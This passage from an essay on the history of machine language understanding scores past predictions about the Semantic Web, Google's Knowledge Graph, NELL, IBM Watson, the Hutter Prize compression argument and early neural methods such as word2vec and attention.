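| Date of sample | Pages with labels | Sites with labels |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | about 38% | 28% |
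| October 2021 | 47% | 41% |
| October 2024 | 51% | 44% |

Gartner's 80% forecast failed badly, since only 28% of sites had labels five years after the deadline. W3Techs (2026) found in February 2026 that 21.6% of websites used none of the formats it tracks, which include the tags that set the title and picture when someone shares a link. Even on this very generous count, the 78.4% of sites that used at least one format were still short of the target 13 years after the deadline. The forecast for most pages by 2017 also failed, but it was much closer, as the share passed half at some point between late 2021 and late 2024. The 15% forecast cannot be scored, because the quoted wording does not specify how extensive an ontology has to be.

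Researchers in the field made vaguer predictions. Cardoso (2007), in *The Semantic Web Vision*, surveyed over 600 academic and industry researchers and put mainstream adoption "five to ten years away". This prediction cannot be scored either, because the result depends on what "mainstream" means. It failed if the word means most sites, but adoption on 38% of pages in 2017 might satisfy a looser definition.

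Labels spread mainly because search engines gave site owners a reason to use them. Four large search companies agreed to support a single vocabulary, schema.org, as Meusel, Petrovski and Bizer describe. Owners who use it can get more prominent search results that show extra details. HTTP Archive's *Structured Data* credits search engines with much of the growth. Most of the vocabulary is still rarely used. According to the trade site PPC Land, thousands of its terms appear on fewer than 1,000 sites each.

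Norvig's argument held up if it is read as a claim that open publishing would not be enough unless something dealt with incompetence and competition. He did not predict that the Semantic Web would fail. Software that adds labels automatically dealt with much of the incompetence, and the prospect of more visitors dealt with much of the problem of competition. Both depended on a few powerful companies deciding which labels were worth having, so the result was less decentralised than the web Berners-Lee had in mind.

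### 895 opinions about 2020

Between December 2009 and January 2010, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked people to choose between two statements about the Semantic Web in 2020. In the sceptical one, it "will not be as fully effective as its creators hoped", and most people online will see little change. In the optimistic one, Berners-Lee and his allies will have achieved it "to a significant degree", and it will clearly have made a difference to average users. Of the 895 respondents, 47% chose the sceptical statement, 41% chose the optimistic one and 12% chose neither.

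Anderson and Rainie also gave separate results for 371 long-standing experts who regularly took part in these surveys. Subtracting those results from the total gives approximate results for the other 524 respondents.

| | All 895 | 371 regulars | Other 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 47% | 52% | about 43% |
| Optimistic | 41% | 38% | about 43% |
| Neither | 12% | 10% | about 13% |

The sceptics' lead therefore came entirely from the regulars, while the newer recruits split evenly. Expertise might explain the difference, but so might how the researchers recruited people. They had searched documents from 1990 to 1995 for anyone who had made predictions about the internet, and several hundred of those people had joined earlier surveys. They hand-picked others for their positions in the industry. The rest came through email lists, Twitter, Facebook and recommendations from other experts.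 Only 15% of respondents described themselves mainly as research scientists and 9% as technology developers or administrators. Norvig and Shirky both responded. Anderson and Rainie warn that respondents selected themselves, so the results do not represent internet experts in general and have no margin of error.

The 47% is a share of votes, not a probability. Each person picked the statement that seemed more likely, without saying how much more likely. If all 895 had thought the sceptical statement had a 51% chance of being right, it would have won 100% of the votes. If we assume that exactly one of the statements had to come true, the average probability for the sceptical statement among those who chose could be anywhere from about 27%, if the sceptics were barely over 50% sure and the optimists were certain, to about 77%, if the reverse were true. Nobody can therefore calculate a Brier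 score from the votes.

Some respondents' views also fell between the two statements. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, chose the optimistic one and wrote, "Yes, but we won't call it that". She added that no one would notice, which was half of what the sceptical statement predicted. Joshua Freeman of Columbia University admitted that he chose the optimistic statement more out of hope than belief.

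By 2020, the sceptics were clearly right about the first half of their statement. Close to half of web pages had labels, but ordinary users had nothing like Lucy's agent, which was supposed to combine facts from independent sites. The second half is more debatable, because people did see boxes of facts about places and celebrities beside their Google results. Those boxes came from the Knowledge Graph, a database that Google alone controlled. In May 2020, Google said that the database drew on hundreds of sources, including licensed data, and gave upcoming events as an example of what came from site owners' labels. The Knowledge Graph is too far from Berners-Lee's vision to count as its success with users, so the sceptical statement held and the optimistic one failed. If the Knowledge Graph is counted as part of the Semantic Web, each statement held in part.

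Some of the written answers were better predictions than either statement. César Córcoles, a professor in Barcelona, expected meaning to come more from "data mining and other statistical techniques" than from anything Berners-Lee had planned. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search company Ask.com, thought artificial intelligence would achieve many of the Semantic Web's goals, but that the Semantic Web was the wrong way to get computers to understand the internet. Both were right about the general direction, though neither prediction was precise enough to score.

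### Google's Knowledge Graph

The Knowledge Graph grew out of Freebase, an open database built by the startup Metaweb, which Google bought in 2010. Volunteers added many of Freebase's entries, and Metaweb imported others from sources such as Wikipedia and the CIA World Factbook. John Giannandrea, Metaweb's former technology chief, said in Xconomy's *Google Gets A Second Brain, Changing Everything About Search* (2012) that the company had "explicitly avoided hard problems about reasoning". It wanted to cover things that formal ontologies ignored, such as roller coasters and cocktail recipes.

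A graph suited this aim because it is easy to extend. If a traditional database has a table of a million people and their dates of birth, adding dates of death means changing the structure of the whole table. In a graph, a date of death is just another link, which can be added only for the people who have died.

The laborious part was making sure that each thing appeared only once. A new fact about "Harrison Ford" is useless if the database contains ten people of that name and nobody can tell which one it describes. Knowing that this Harrison Ford is a film actor narrows the choice, and a year of birth usually settles it. The more facts the graph already holds, the easier it is to place new ones. Lenat had hoped that Cyc's existing knowledge would similarly help it learn to read. At Google the approach worked, but for the much narrower job of matching new facts to the right entries.

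When Google launched the Knowledge Graph in May 2012, it contained over 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts, about seven per object. By May 2020 it had 500 billion facts about five billion things, or about 100 each. Google decided what to add by using its search records to see what people wanted to know. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* explained that people want to know which books Charles Dickens wrote, but with Frank Lloyd Wright they are more interested in which buildings he designed.

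Google was much more ambitious in its launch post than Metaweb had been. It called the graph a "critical first step" towards a kind of search that "understands the world a bit more like people do", and ended the post with the hope of a "Star Trek computer". Google set no date or test for these predictions, so they cannot be scored.

### Looking up facts and understanding questions

The Knowledge Graph is a great success by the standards of a search engine, but that does not mean it made progress on language. To answer "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?", an example from Google's help pages, a program has to recognise that "Eiffel Tower" names a particular thing, work out that "how tall" refers to its height, and look the height up. The graph can do the last step if it contains the fact, and it helps with the first because it stores alternative names, such as "the Fresh Prince" for Will Smith.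 But it contributes little to the second step, and people can phrase a question in endless ways. Lenat's question about the President's height when Donald Trump was born shows the same gap on a larger scale, because Google had each fact but did not combine them.

The graph did help with one kind of ambiguity. "Taj Mahal" can mean a monument, a musician, a casino or a local Indian restaurant, and a search engine that only matches words mixes them up. In 2012 Google dealt with this by listing the main possibilities and letting the user click on one. That was sensible, because nobody could tell from the two words alone which was meant, but it left the choice to the user. A program translating Bar-Hillel's story about the box in the pen has to choose the meaning of "pen" without a user to ask, and a database of celebrities and landmarks is unlikely to help it.

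Berners-Lee had already drawn this distinction in a 2006 W3C slide comparing the Semantic Web with natural-language processing. The slide describes words as things that nobody owns, whose meaning comes from use and keeps changing, and calls defining them in terms of an ontology "never complete and a waste of time". That held up as a claim about how machines would come to handle language. Today's best language programs learned from text, although developers sometimes connect them to knowledge graphs to look up facts. The rest of the comparison has aged badly. Berners-Lee credited language processing only with helping machines to "find stuff" and reserved "widespread inference" for the Semantic Web, but Claude, which learned from text, could infer that a box would not fit inside a writing pen.

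## Programs that read the web to fill a database, 2005 to 2015

People write down most of what they know in ordinary sentences, and neither Cyc nor the Semantic Web could use those sentences until someone had restated them in a formal language. Some researchers agreed with Lenat that machines needed a large store of explicit facts, but expected learning programs to restate the sentences and fill the store.

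Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had this idea early. In the abstract of a talk, *Machine Learning and Extracting Information from the Web* (Mitchell, 2001), he imagined asking a search engine which Java programming jobs were open in a particular town and getting the jobs themselves instead of a list of pages containing the word "java". In 2005 he published "Reading the Web: A Breakthrough Goal for AI" in *AI Magazine*. By 2007 he was planning a program that would read the web continuously and store what it found. According to a summary of the plan by Sduggan (2007), it would need only "10 minutes per day" of a person's time.

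In 2006, Oren Etzioni, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella of the University of Washington urged AI researchers to take up machine reading, which they described as the automatic, unsupervised understanding of text. Etzioni argued in later lecture slides that AI needs a massive amount of knowledge. He listed Cyc, online games and volunteers as possible sources, each with a question mark, and concluded that acquiring knowledge "has to be automatic". This was a fairly bold claim about the route to language understanding, since Cycorp was still adding rules by hand.

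### Getting facts out of sentences

The Washington group already had a working system, KnowItAll, which Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues described in *Unsupervised Named-Entity Extraction from the Web* (2005). It collected lists of scientists, politicians and other categories without any hand-labelled examples. It started from phrases that work for almost any category, like "such as". If a page mentions "cities such as Lyon and Turin", then Lyon and Turin are probably cities. Its successor, TextRunner, used general patterns in English sentences to extract triples of any kind, without needing a list of relations to look for.

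*Machine Reading at the University of Washington*, by Poon, Christensen and colleagues, uses kale to explain why filling a database from the web gets difficult. One page may say that kale contains calcium and another that "calcium is found in kale", which a program has to recognise as the same fact. There may be no page that says kale helps to prevent osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. The program then has to infer this from the facts that kale contains calcium and that calcium helps to prevent the disease.

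These programs relied mainly on repetition. A program may misread one sentence, but it is unlikely to misread many different sentences in the same way. If it has a 5% chance of getting the same false fact from each of three sentences, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting it from all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Real errors are often not independent, because websites copy from one another. Poon and colleagues wanted programs to begin with facts that many pages repeat and use them to interpret the far larger number that appear only once or twice.

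The systems that analyzed text most closely were also the hardest to run on the whole web. TextRunner could extract billions of facts, but only shallow ones from simple sentences. When the group had its systems read biomedical papers and answer questions about them, USP gave more than three times as many correct answers as TextRunner, and LOFT gave more than six times as many, but both were much less scalable.

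Poon and colleagues said an ideal system would go all the way from raw text to answers, be accurate, handle the entire web, need very little human effort, and keep learning from new text and from its users. They thought the most promising approach was Markov logic, which attaches weights to logical rules so that strong evidence can override them. Today's best language programs do not work this way. But the group correctly argued that hand-written rules and labelled examples would take too much work at the scale of the web, so a system would have to get its training signal from the text itself.

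### How NELL worked

Mitchell's team started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, on 12 January 2010 and meant it to run day and night, forever. Each day it was supposed to extract more facts than the day before and get better at extracting them. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes the system in detail.

1. People gave NELL an ontology with hundreds of categories, such as athlete and sport, and relations between them, such as which athlete plays which sport. They also gave it about a dozen examples of each, and 500 million web pages.
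2. Several learning programs studied the examples. Each used a different kind of evidence.
3. The programs looked through the web for new examples and scored them.
4. NELL compared the scores with one another and with the ontology.
5. The best-supported candidates went into the knowledge base. The learning programs then trained again, using the new entries as extra examples.

The programs could disagree because they looked at different things. This is how they might judge whether Pittsburgh is a city.

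| Evidence | What would count in favour |
|---|---|
| Spelling | The name ends in "burgh" |
| Nearby words | The name often follows "mayor of" |
| Page layout | The name appears in a list with known cities |
| Pictures | An image search for the name returns pictures like those for known cities |
| Learned vectors | The list of numbers that represents the name is close to the lists for known cities |

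A sixth program ran new web searches and looked at the words around the name in the results. By 2018, NELL had 293 categories and 461 relations. It learned several separate ways to recognise each one, so it had over 4,100 things to learn.

Mitchell and colleagues called the links between these tasks coupling constraints. If the spelling program accepts a name as a city and the page-layout program rejects it, at least one is wrong, and NELL can detect this without human help. The ontology adds more checks. For example, the relation "athlete plays sport" requires an athlete, so if a program proposes that Pittsburgh plays hockey in this sense, evidence that Pittsburgh is a city counts against the proposal.

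Checking one program against another was a clever way to get by with few examples. A program that learns from a dozen examples of cities will make plenty of mistakes, but a second program trained on different evidence will often make different ones. If each wrongly accepts 10% of bad candidates, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad candidates will get past both.

### How one error leads to others

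Training a program on its own output is risky. *How and Why Computers Read the Web*, a tutorial by Hruschka (2017), gives a simple example of the method. A program looking for companies starts with two phrases, "X is headquartered in" and "is the CEO of X", and finds Google and Apple. It then looks at how people write about Google and Apple to find more phrases that indicate a company.

One mistake in this process can lead to many more. "Apple" often comes before "pie", so the program might treat "X pie" as a sign of a company and add cherry and pumpkin to its list. It could then learn "a bowl of X" from text about cherries, and add soup. Each step follows the same rule that correctly found Google, but by the end the program would have hundreds of wrong examples that make soup look like a typical company.

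NELL's other learning programs would probably prevent this mistake, since "cherry" rarely appears in lists of companies. But the checks could not be very strict, because some words belong to two categories. NELL allowed a phrase to have several categories if the evidence was strong, and Mitchell and colleagues gave the example of "apple", which is both a food and a company. NELL therefore faced a version of Bar-Hillel's problem with "pen" while it was still building the knowledge that was supposed to help solve it. Lenat had got stuck on a similar problem with Cyc, but NELL could at least get started, because counting the words around a name takes much less understanding than translating a sentence into logic.

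### What NELL learned

*The New York Times* reported that by October 2010 NELL had about 390,000 facts, with an estimated accuracy of 87%. That is impressive for nine months of mostly unsupervised reading, but it implies that about 51,000 of the facts were wrong, and errors accumulate when a program combines facts. If errors are independent and each fact has an 87% chance of being right, a conclusion that needs two facts has about a 76% chance of being right, and one that needs three has about a 66% chance. Cyc's staff checked general rules by hand to avoid this accumulation of errors.

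By 2018, NELL's knowledge base held about 120 million beliefs, including that people serve tea with biscuits. Each belief had a confidence weight, and the total includes those with low weights, so it is not directly comparable with the 390,000. NELL had also begun to infer beliefs it had not read and to suggest new relations for its ontology.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that NELL's knowledge base contained many incorrect beliefs. The program that used learned vectors put 88% of new phrases in the right category at its first attempt, but it was less accurate for other relations, possibly because it had fewer examples of them. The team thought researchers were still in "the very early stages" of studying systems like NELL and had little understanding of how to keep them from reaching a plateau. The project had been much more ambitious in its first year, when Mitchell, Betteridge and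 colleagues (2010), in *Never Ending Learning*, set the task of acquiring "a growing competence without asymptote", meaning competence that would never level off.

*Information extraction* (Nastase, 2012), a set of lecture slides that describes NELL, gives the project's intended result as "a knowledge base that reflects the content of the Web". Taken as a prediction of what machine reading would produce within a decade, that goal failed by a wide margin. By 2018, NELL had 1.233 billion pages to read and held 120 million beliefs, about one for every ten pages. This ratio somewhat overstates the shortfall, because many pages repeat the same facts and others contain none worth storing. But an ordinary encyclopedia article contains dozens of facts, and most would not fit any of NELL's 461 relations. No other program had put most of the web's factual content into a knowledge base by 2015 either.

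Slides for another talk, *Raising a Computer* (Mitchell), make the broader claim that teaching a computer to read the web is "a path toward disruptive AI progress". Training programs on web text did lead to disruptive progress, but through language models, which do not organize what they read into an ontology. Mitchell was not entirely committed to NELL, and in the same slides he put half of his bets on studying how the human brain processes language.

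### Watson

The most famous program of this period was IBM's Watson. In February 2011, it beat two of the best human players of *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz in which contestants hear a clue and name what it describes. Etzioni's slides list Watson as an example of machine reading, but unlike NELL, it did most of its reading after receiving the clue.

Watson first analysed the clue to work out what kind of answer it called for. Then it searched its sources for candidates and kept a large number of them, since it could not answer correctly if it discarded the right one early. Many separate programs scored each candidate. One might check whether it was the right kind of thing, another whether the dates fitted, and another how closely a passage that mentioned it matched the clue. *Beyond TREC-QA* (2013), a set of lecture slides on question answering, emphasises that all these components estimated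 their own confidence and that Watson learned how to combine the estimates. Watson could then decline to answer if its best candidate's final score was below a threshold.

A mistake in the first game shows a disadvantage of this approach. Under the heading "U.S. Cities", the clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago, but Watson answered Toronto, with low confidence. A program that reasoned from rules, as Cyc did, would have excluded Toronto because it is in Canada. Watson treated the heading as one more piece of evidence, which was usually sensible because *Jeopardy!* headings are often puns or only loosely related to the answers.

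Watson's sources included encyclopedias, news articles and thesauruses, along with databases such as DBpedia. The databases were useful for checking candidate answers, for example to confirm that one was a country. But in 2010, Watson's developers reported that it could simply look up the answer in a curated database for fewer than 2% of clues. As with Google's Knowledge Graph, storing facts did little to help a program work out what a question was asking for. If earlier programs had mainly lacked explicit facts, Watson should have relied much more on its databases, which included several of the largest available.

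Watson's success also depended on the kind of question. An earlier program that searched the web for answers to *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* did badly on the easiest questions. *1 Billion Pages = 1 Million Dollars?* (2012) explains that human contestants almost always got the first few questions right, but some answers were so obvious that nobody had put them on a web page. Even a program that was right 95% of the time on early questions would have only a 77% chance of reaching $1,000, because it had to answer five in a row (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The program's developers still thought it would beat most people in a contest over a single hard question. A program that looks for written facts can therefore answer questions that people find hard and still lack the knowledge that Lenat and Bar-Hillel worried about.

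### From quizzes to hospitals

After the broadcast, IBM promoted medicine as one of Watson's main uses. IBM said Watson would read medical journals and patients' records and help doctors choose treatments, especially for cancer. The promise to help doctors is too vague to score, because almost any use could satisfy it. If IBM meant that Watson would become a routine part of cancer treatment, the prediction failed.

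MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, spent about $62 million on a Watson project, according to a University of Texas audit, and ended it before using the system to treat patients. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect advice from Watson for Oncology, a product that doctors at another cancer hospital had trained largely on made-up cases. IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business to an investment firm in January 2022.

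Some of the trouble had little to do with language. MD Anderson, for instance, changed its records software during the project. But the methods that won *Jeopardy!* were also a poor fit for a hospital. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one accepted answer, which appears in many sources, so Watson could gather support for it from several passages. A doctor's note may be full of abbreviations and contain information recorded nowhere else, so a program that misreads it has no second version to check. The best treatment for the patient may not be written down anywhere, and specialists may disagree about it. In its optimism, IBM assumed that a program good at finding well-documented answers would also do well when the answer was not in the documents.

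### Storing facts or storing text

Etzioni was right that machines would have to acquire knowledge automatically, even to fill databases. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of the field, describes automatic extraction as the core method for building large knowledge bases and lists companies that adopted it in the 2010s, including Google, Amazon and Alibaba. These databases are useful when a company needs a definite entry for each product or person. Someone can also correct a wrong entry without retraining a model.

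Storing what was read in a database also limited how well a program could understand language. NELL had to fit each sentence into its ontology as soon as it read it, before anyone had asked a question, and it lost whatever did not fit. In a thesis talk, *Learning Knowledge From Text* (Angeli, 2015), Gabor Angeli of Stanford gave the example "A graduated cylinder is best to measure the volume of a liquid", which is hard to turn into a triple without inventing a relation for it. Angeli proposed keeping the sentences as text and building a program that could judge from them whether a new statement was true. On his slides, he marked storing text as "easier" and querying it as "hard!". The program no longer has to force each sentence into a fixed format, but it has to deal with every way of phrasing a fact when a question arrives.

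Language models later went further than these programs by learning facts in training without storing each one as a separate entry. It was not yet obvious in 2015 that they would do this. Reading still looked unsolved in 2019, when Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis titled a book chapter *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* and wrote of a "someday" when machines could really read.

Mitchell has since described a broader shift from writing intelligent programs by hand to training them. In a lecture recorded for a podcast, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2026), he said that researchers had discovered about a decade earlier that training was "much more successful". NELL already learned to read through training, but people had decided in advance most of the kinds of fact it could look for.

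## Predictions that learning from text would be enough, 2006 to 2016

A program that predicts text can check each guess against the next word on the page, so unlike NELL, it needs no list of the kinds of fact to look for. In 2006, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter began offering money to anyone who could compress a 100-million-character extract from Wikipedia more tightly than the previous record holder. The fund was €50,000, and beating the record by 5% earned 5% of it. The Hutter Prize's organisers write in their FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, that "compression ratios can be regarded as intelligence measures".

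Matt Mahoney, whose program held the record when the contest began, argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that predicting text well is as hard as any other problem in text-based AI, and that a perfect compressor could pass the Turing test.

### How prediction shortens a file

A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. In arithmetic coding, which the best compressors use, every possible text has its own stretch of the line from 0 to 1, and the length of the stretch equals the text's probability. To identify a text, the compressor writes a binary fraction that falls inside its stretch. Each binary digit halves the part of the line still in play, so L digits narrow it to a length of 2^(−L). For a text with probability p,

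2^(−L) = p, so L = −log₂ p

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given everything before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so each symbol adds −log₂ p bits to the file, where p here is the probability the program gave that symbol. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The decompressor makes the same predictions in the same order, so it can turn the code back into text.

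Knowledge of the world makes some words easier to predict. For example, two hypothetical programs are given all but the last word of the sentence "The toy box would not fit in the playpen because the box was too big". One has learned only grammar, while the other has also learned how containers work. The probabilities are invented.

| Last word | Grammar only | Grammar and containers |
|---|---|---|
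| big | 5%, or 4.3 bits | 60%, or 0.7 bits |
| small | 5%, or 4.3 bits | 0.1%, or 10 bits |

The second program saves 3.6 bits on the real sentence. If the word had been "small", its confidence would have added many bits, so, as with the Brier score, a program does best on average by using the probabilities it actually estimates. Nobody has to write down the rule about containers, since any program that learns it from other sentences will produce a smaller file.

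If a program can calculate the probability of any text, it can calculate the probability of an answer a to a question q as P(qa)/P(q). For example, if the question alone has a probability of four in a billion and the question followed by "yes" has a probability of three in a billion, the program should answer "yes" 75% of the time. A program with the same probabilities as a person would give the same spread of answers, so a judge in Turing's test could not tell the program from the person.

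Mahoney thought hand-coding had failed for 50 years because it took too much work, and gave Cyc as an example. He called it "an open question" whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone. But he suspected that any knowledge a written test can check can also be learned from words, just as a blind person can learn that the sky is blue by being told.

### What the argument leaves out

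Mahoney had a good answer to the objection that people understand language but are terrible at compressing it. He argued that people are good at the hard part, which is judging that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". They fail at the easy part, which is producing exactly the same probabilities every time so that the text can be decompressed. No two people would agree on those probabilities.

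The objection that a program can compress well without understanding much is harder to answer. A 1,000-word article has about 6,000 characters, and at roughly one bit per character it compresses to about 6,000 bits. The 3.6 bits saved by knowing about containers are 0.06% of that. Two programs could therefore score almost the same even though only one can tell why the box does not fit. The Turing-test argument assumes perfect probabilities, so it has little bearing on a program whose probabilities are only close to perfect.

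The contest's results show how little one can conclude from a good compression score. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Mahoney's program shrank the extract to 18.3 million bytes in March 2006, and by November 2017 Alexander Rhatushnyak had reduced it to 15.3 million, an improvement from 1.47 to 1.22 bits per character. Mahoney had estimated that English contains about one bit per character for a human reader, plus about 0.25 for punctuation and capitals. The 2017 program was therefore roughly level with people, yet it was no use for conversation. The comparison is loose, because the extract is full of formatting code that compresses easily and nobody had measured how well people predict it.

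The rules also excluded the kind of program that later worked. The organisers counted the decompressor's size as part of the total, to stop contestants from hiding a copy of the text in it. A neural network with a billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 2 billion bytes, 20 times the size of the original file.

Mahoney wanted to relax the limits on memory and computing power as hardware improved, but not the limit on text. He chose a gigabyte for his own larger benchmark partly because a person takes in about that much language in a lifetime. He thought that with far more text, programs could simply count how often phrases occur, which would produce worse models of language. Developers have since trained language models on thousands of gigabytes of text, and the models became much better.

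### Google's case for counting

Three researchers at Google, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), endorsed counting phrases, writing in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that "memorization is a good policy if you have a lot of training data". In 2006, Google had released counts for word sequences up to five words long from a trillion words of web text. If a collection of text contains "fit in the" 1,000 times and "fit in the box" 50 times, a program using those counts gives "box" a 5% chance of coming after "fit in the".

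They had two reasons for preferring raw text to ontologies. The first was cost. A project that encoded part of a chemistry textbook had spent $10,000 per page, which would come to $10 quadrillion for the trillion pages then on the web. The second was that an ontology leaves most of the ambiguity in place. Even if a web page has a formal label for company names, hundreds of businesses are called Joe's Pizza. "HP" probably means Hewlett-Packard in a column of technology companies and Helmerich & Payne in a column of stock symbols, and a program can learn this by comparing millions of tables. (Their other complaints about the Semantic Web mostly repeated Norvig's from 2006.)

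The article recommends learning from unlabelled text because there is so much more of it than labelled text. It also argues that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. For example, a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did badly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well when it had millions.

Halevy and his colleagues were right about ontologies and unlabelled text, but wrong about how to model the text. They advised against parametric models, which summarise the data in a fixed set of adjustable numbers, and against abstract representations with no counterpart in ordinary words. Today's language models are parametric and depend on abstract representations.

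Counting word sequences is limited because most of them never appear in the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10²⁵ possible five-word sequences, and a trillion-word collection contains at most 10¹² of them, or one in ten trillion. Nearly all the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary English. Five words are also too few. In Bar-Hillel's story, a five-word window ending in "pen" includes "box" but not "toy", which is two sentences earlier.

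Halevy and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that the trillion words could support a complete model of some tasks "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data". Google returned to the subject in Gupta's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2017), which is about images, and credited deeper models and more computing power as well as data.

### Church's pendulum

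Kenneth Church, who had helped revive statistical methods around 1990, thought they would soon run out of easy problems. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) described a field that switched approaches every 20 years, favouring learning from data in the 1950s, rules and theory in the 1970s, and data again in the 1990s. For the 2010s he wrote "A Return to Rationalism?", meaning rules and theory.

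He argued in part that popular methods could not learn some things even in principle. AT&T had collected comments from its telephone operators and had people label each comment as good or bad for the company. An insult such as "Mickey Mouse" was bad if it described AT&T and good if it described a competitor. Many programs judge a text by adding up a score for each feature, and no set of scores can handle this. Suppose the score starts at *c*, an insult adds *a*, a mention of AT&T adds *b*, and a positive total means good.

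- An insult about a competitor is good, so a + c > 0.
- Praise for AT&T is good, so b + c > 0.
- An insult about AT&T is bad, so a + b + c < 0.
- Praise for a competitor is bad, so c < 0.

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + 2c > 0, and adding the last two gives a + b + 2c < 0, so the lines can't all be true.

This limit is real, but a neural network with a middle layer can overcome it, as linguistic rules can. The network can learn from examples to have a unit that responds only when an insult and AT&T appear together. Church mentioned such layers only briefly, as a concession to critics of the earliest networks.

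Church's firmest forecast was that machine translation would make increasing use of "richer and richer linguistic representations", such as explicit grammar. This forecast failed. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural networks, which had less grammar built in than the systems they replaced. Church was recommending that students study syntax in order to put it into their systems, so his forecast does not seem to cover any rich representations that the networks may learn on their own.

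Church was not very committed to the pendulum. In a footnote, he admitted that it wrongly implies a peak of rationalism in the 1930s. A blogger's notes on *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* quote a later remark, apparently Church's own, that the forecast was "more of a plea for inclusiveness". Taken as a forecast for the 2010s, it was wrong about both the method and the decade.

### One network for many tasks, and words as vectors

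In 2008, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston of NEC Labs published "A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing", which offered an alternative to both rules and counts. At the time, researchers usually built a separate system for each task and chose its features by hand. Collobert and Weston trained one neural network to label parts of speech, find names and work out who did what to whom, and the tasks shared some of the network's parameters.

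They also trained it on unlabelled text from Wikipedia. The network saw a short passage and a copy in which a random word had replaced the middle one, and it learned to give the real passage a higher score. This training improved its performance on the labelled tasks. They made no forecast, but their method is much closer to how language models work than anything Halevy and his colleagues recommended a year later.

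In such a network, each word is a vector, or list of numbers. The idea caught on after 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that quickly learned vectors for huge vocabularies by predicting which words appear near each other. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Directions can also represent relationships between words, as in the analogy "Paris is to France as what is to Italy?" Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two made-up numbers per word are enough to show the method.

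| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) |
| Paris | (2, 4) |
| Italy | (6, 1) |
| Rome | (6.1, 3.9) |
| Milan | (6.2, 2.5) |

Subtracting France from Paris gives (0, 3), which is roughly the step from a country to its capital. Adding that to Italy gives (6, 4), and the nearest word is Rome. A knowledge graph can answer the same question because it stores the link (Rome, capital of, Italy). Here the link is implicit in the positions of the words, and nobody specified "capital of" as a relation to look for. The method is less reliable than looking up a stored fact, and programs usually exclude the words in the question because one of them is often the nearest.

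These vectors did not solve Bar-Hillel's problem, because "pen" had the same vector in a sentence about toddlers as in one about ink. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning (2015) describes such a vector as an average of all a word's senses, weighted by how often people use each one. In one experiment he discusses, the vector for "cell" moved away from "dungeon" and towards "phone" around 2000.

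### A sentence in a single vector

The next step was to represent whole sentences. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one neural network to turn an English sentence into a vector of fixed size and a second to produce a French sentence from that vector. Nobody gave the system a grammar or a table of phrases. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures how much of a translation's wording matches human translations, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system.

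At a workshop in 2014, Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin objected to this approach, saying that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. The system used 8,000 numbers per sentence, while a 100-word sentence contains only about 600 bits of information at one bit per character, so the vector had more than enough capacity. Sutskever and his co-authors also reported good results on long sentences. But other researchers found that similar systems got much worse as sentences grew, because a network has to learn to fit everything into the vector before it is clear which parts will matter.

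Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published the solution the same year. Their network kept a vector for every word and could refer back to all of them. Ilya Sutskever explained this technique, called attention, in an interview with Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. At each step the network compares a query with every word of the input, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the words' vectors. While translating "pen", for example, it might put a weight of 0.6 on "pen", 0.3 on "box" and a total of 0.1 on the other words.

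Attention takes a lot of computation because every step involves the entire input. Translating 100 words into 100 words takes 10,000 comparisons, and translating 10,000 words into 10,000 takes 100 million. The approach lasted anyway, and today's language models keep a vector for each word or piece of a word and use attention to combine them. Mooney was therefore right that fitting a whole sentence into a single vector was a design to avoid, although he was wrong that it was strictly impossible.

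### Sutskever on large networks

At a machine-learning conference in December 2014, Sutskever ended his talk on the translation system by saying that training a very big neural network on a big dataset guarantees success. He blamed the failures of earlier networks on slow computers and small datasets in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post quoted in ArnoldIT's *Deep Learning in 4000 Words* (2015).

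He had an argument for this as well as results. Neurons can fire only about ten times in a tenth of a second, yet people can recognise an object in that time. So ten steps must be enough, provided that many neurons work in parallel at each step. University of Toronto course slides from 2018 apply the same reasoning to every task that people can do that quickly. The argument is reasonable for recognising a cat but much weaker for reading a contract, which takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

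Sutskever's guarantee also has the same weakness as Lenat's knowledge pump. As worded, it could not be proved wrong, because a believer could always say that a network that failed was too small. Its record is better, since larger networks did keep improving, whereas more assertions did not get Cyc to read.

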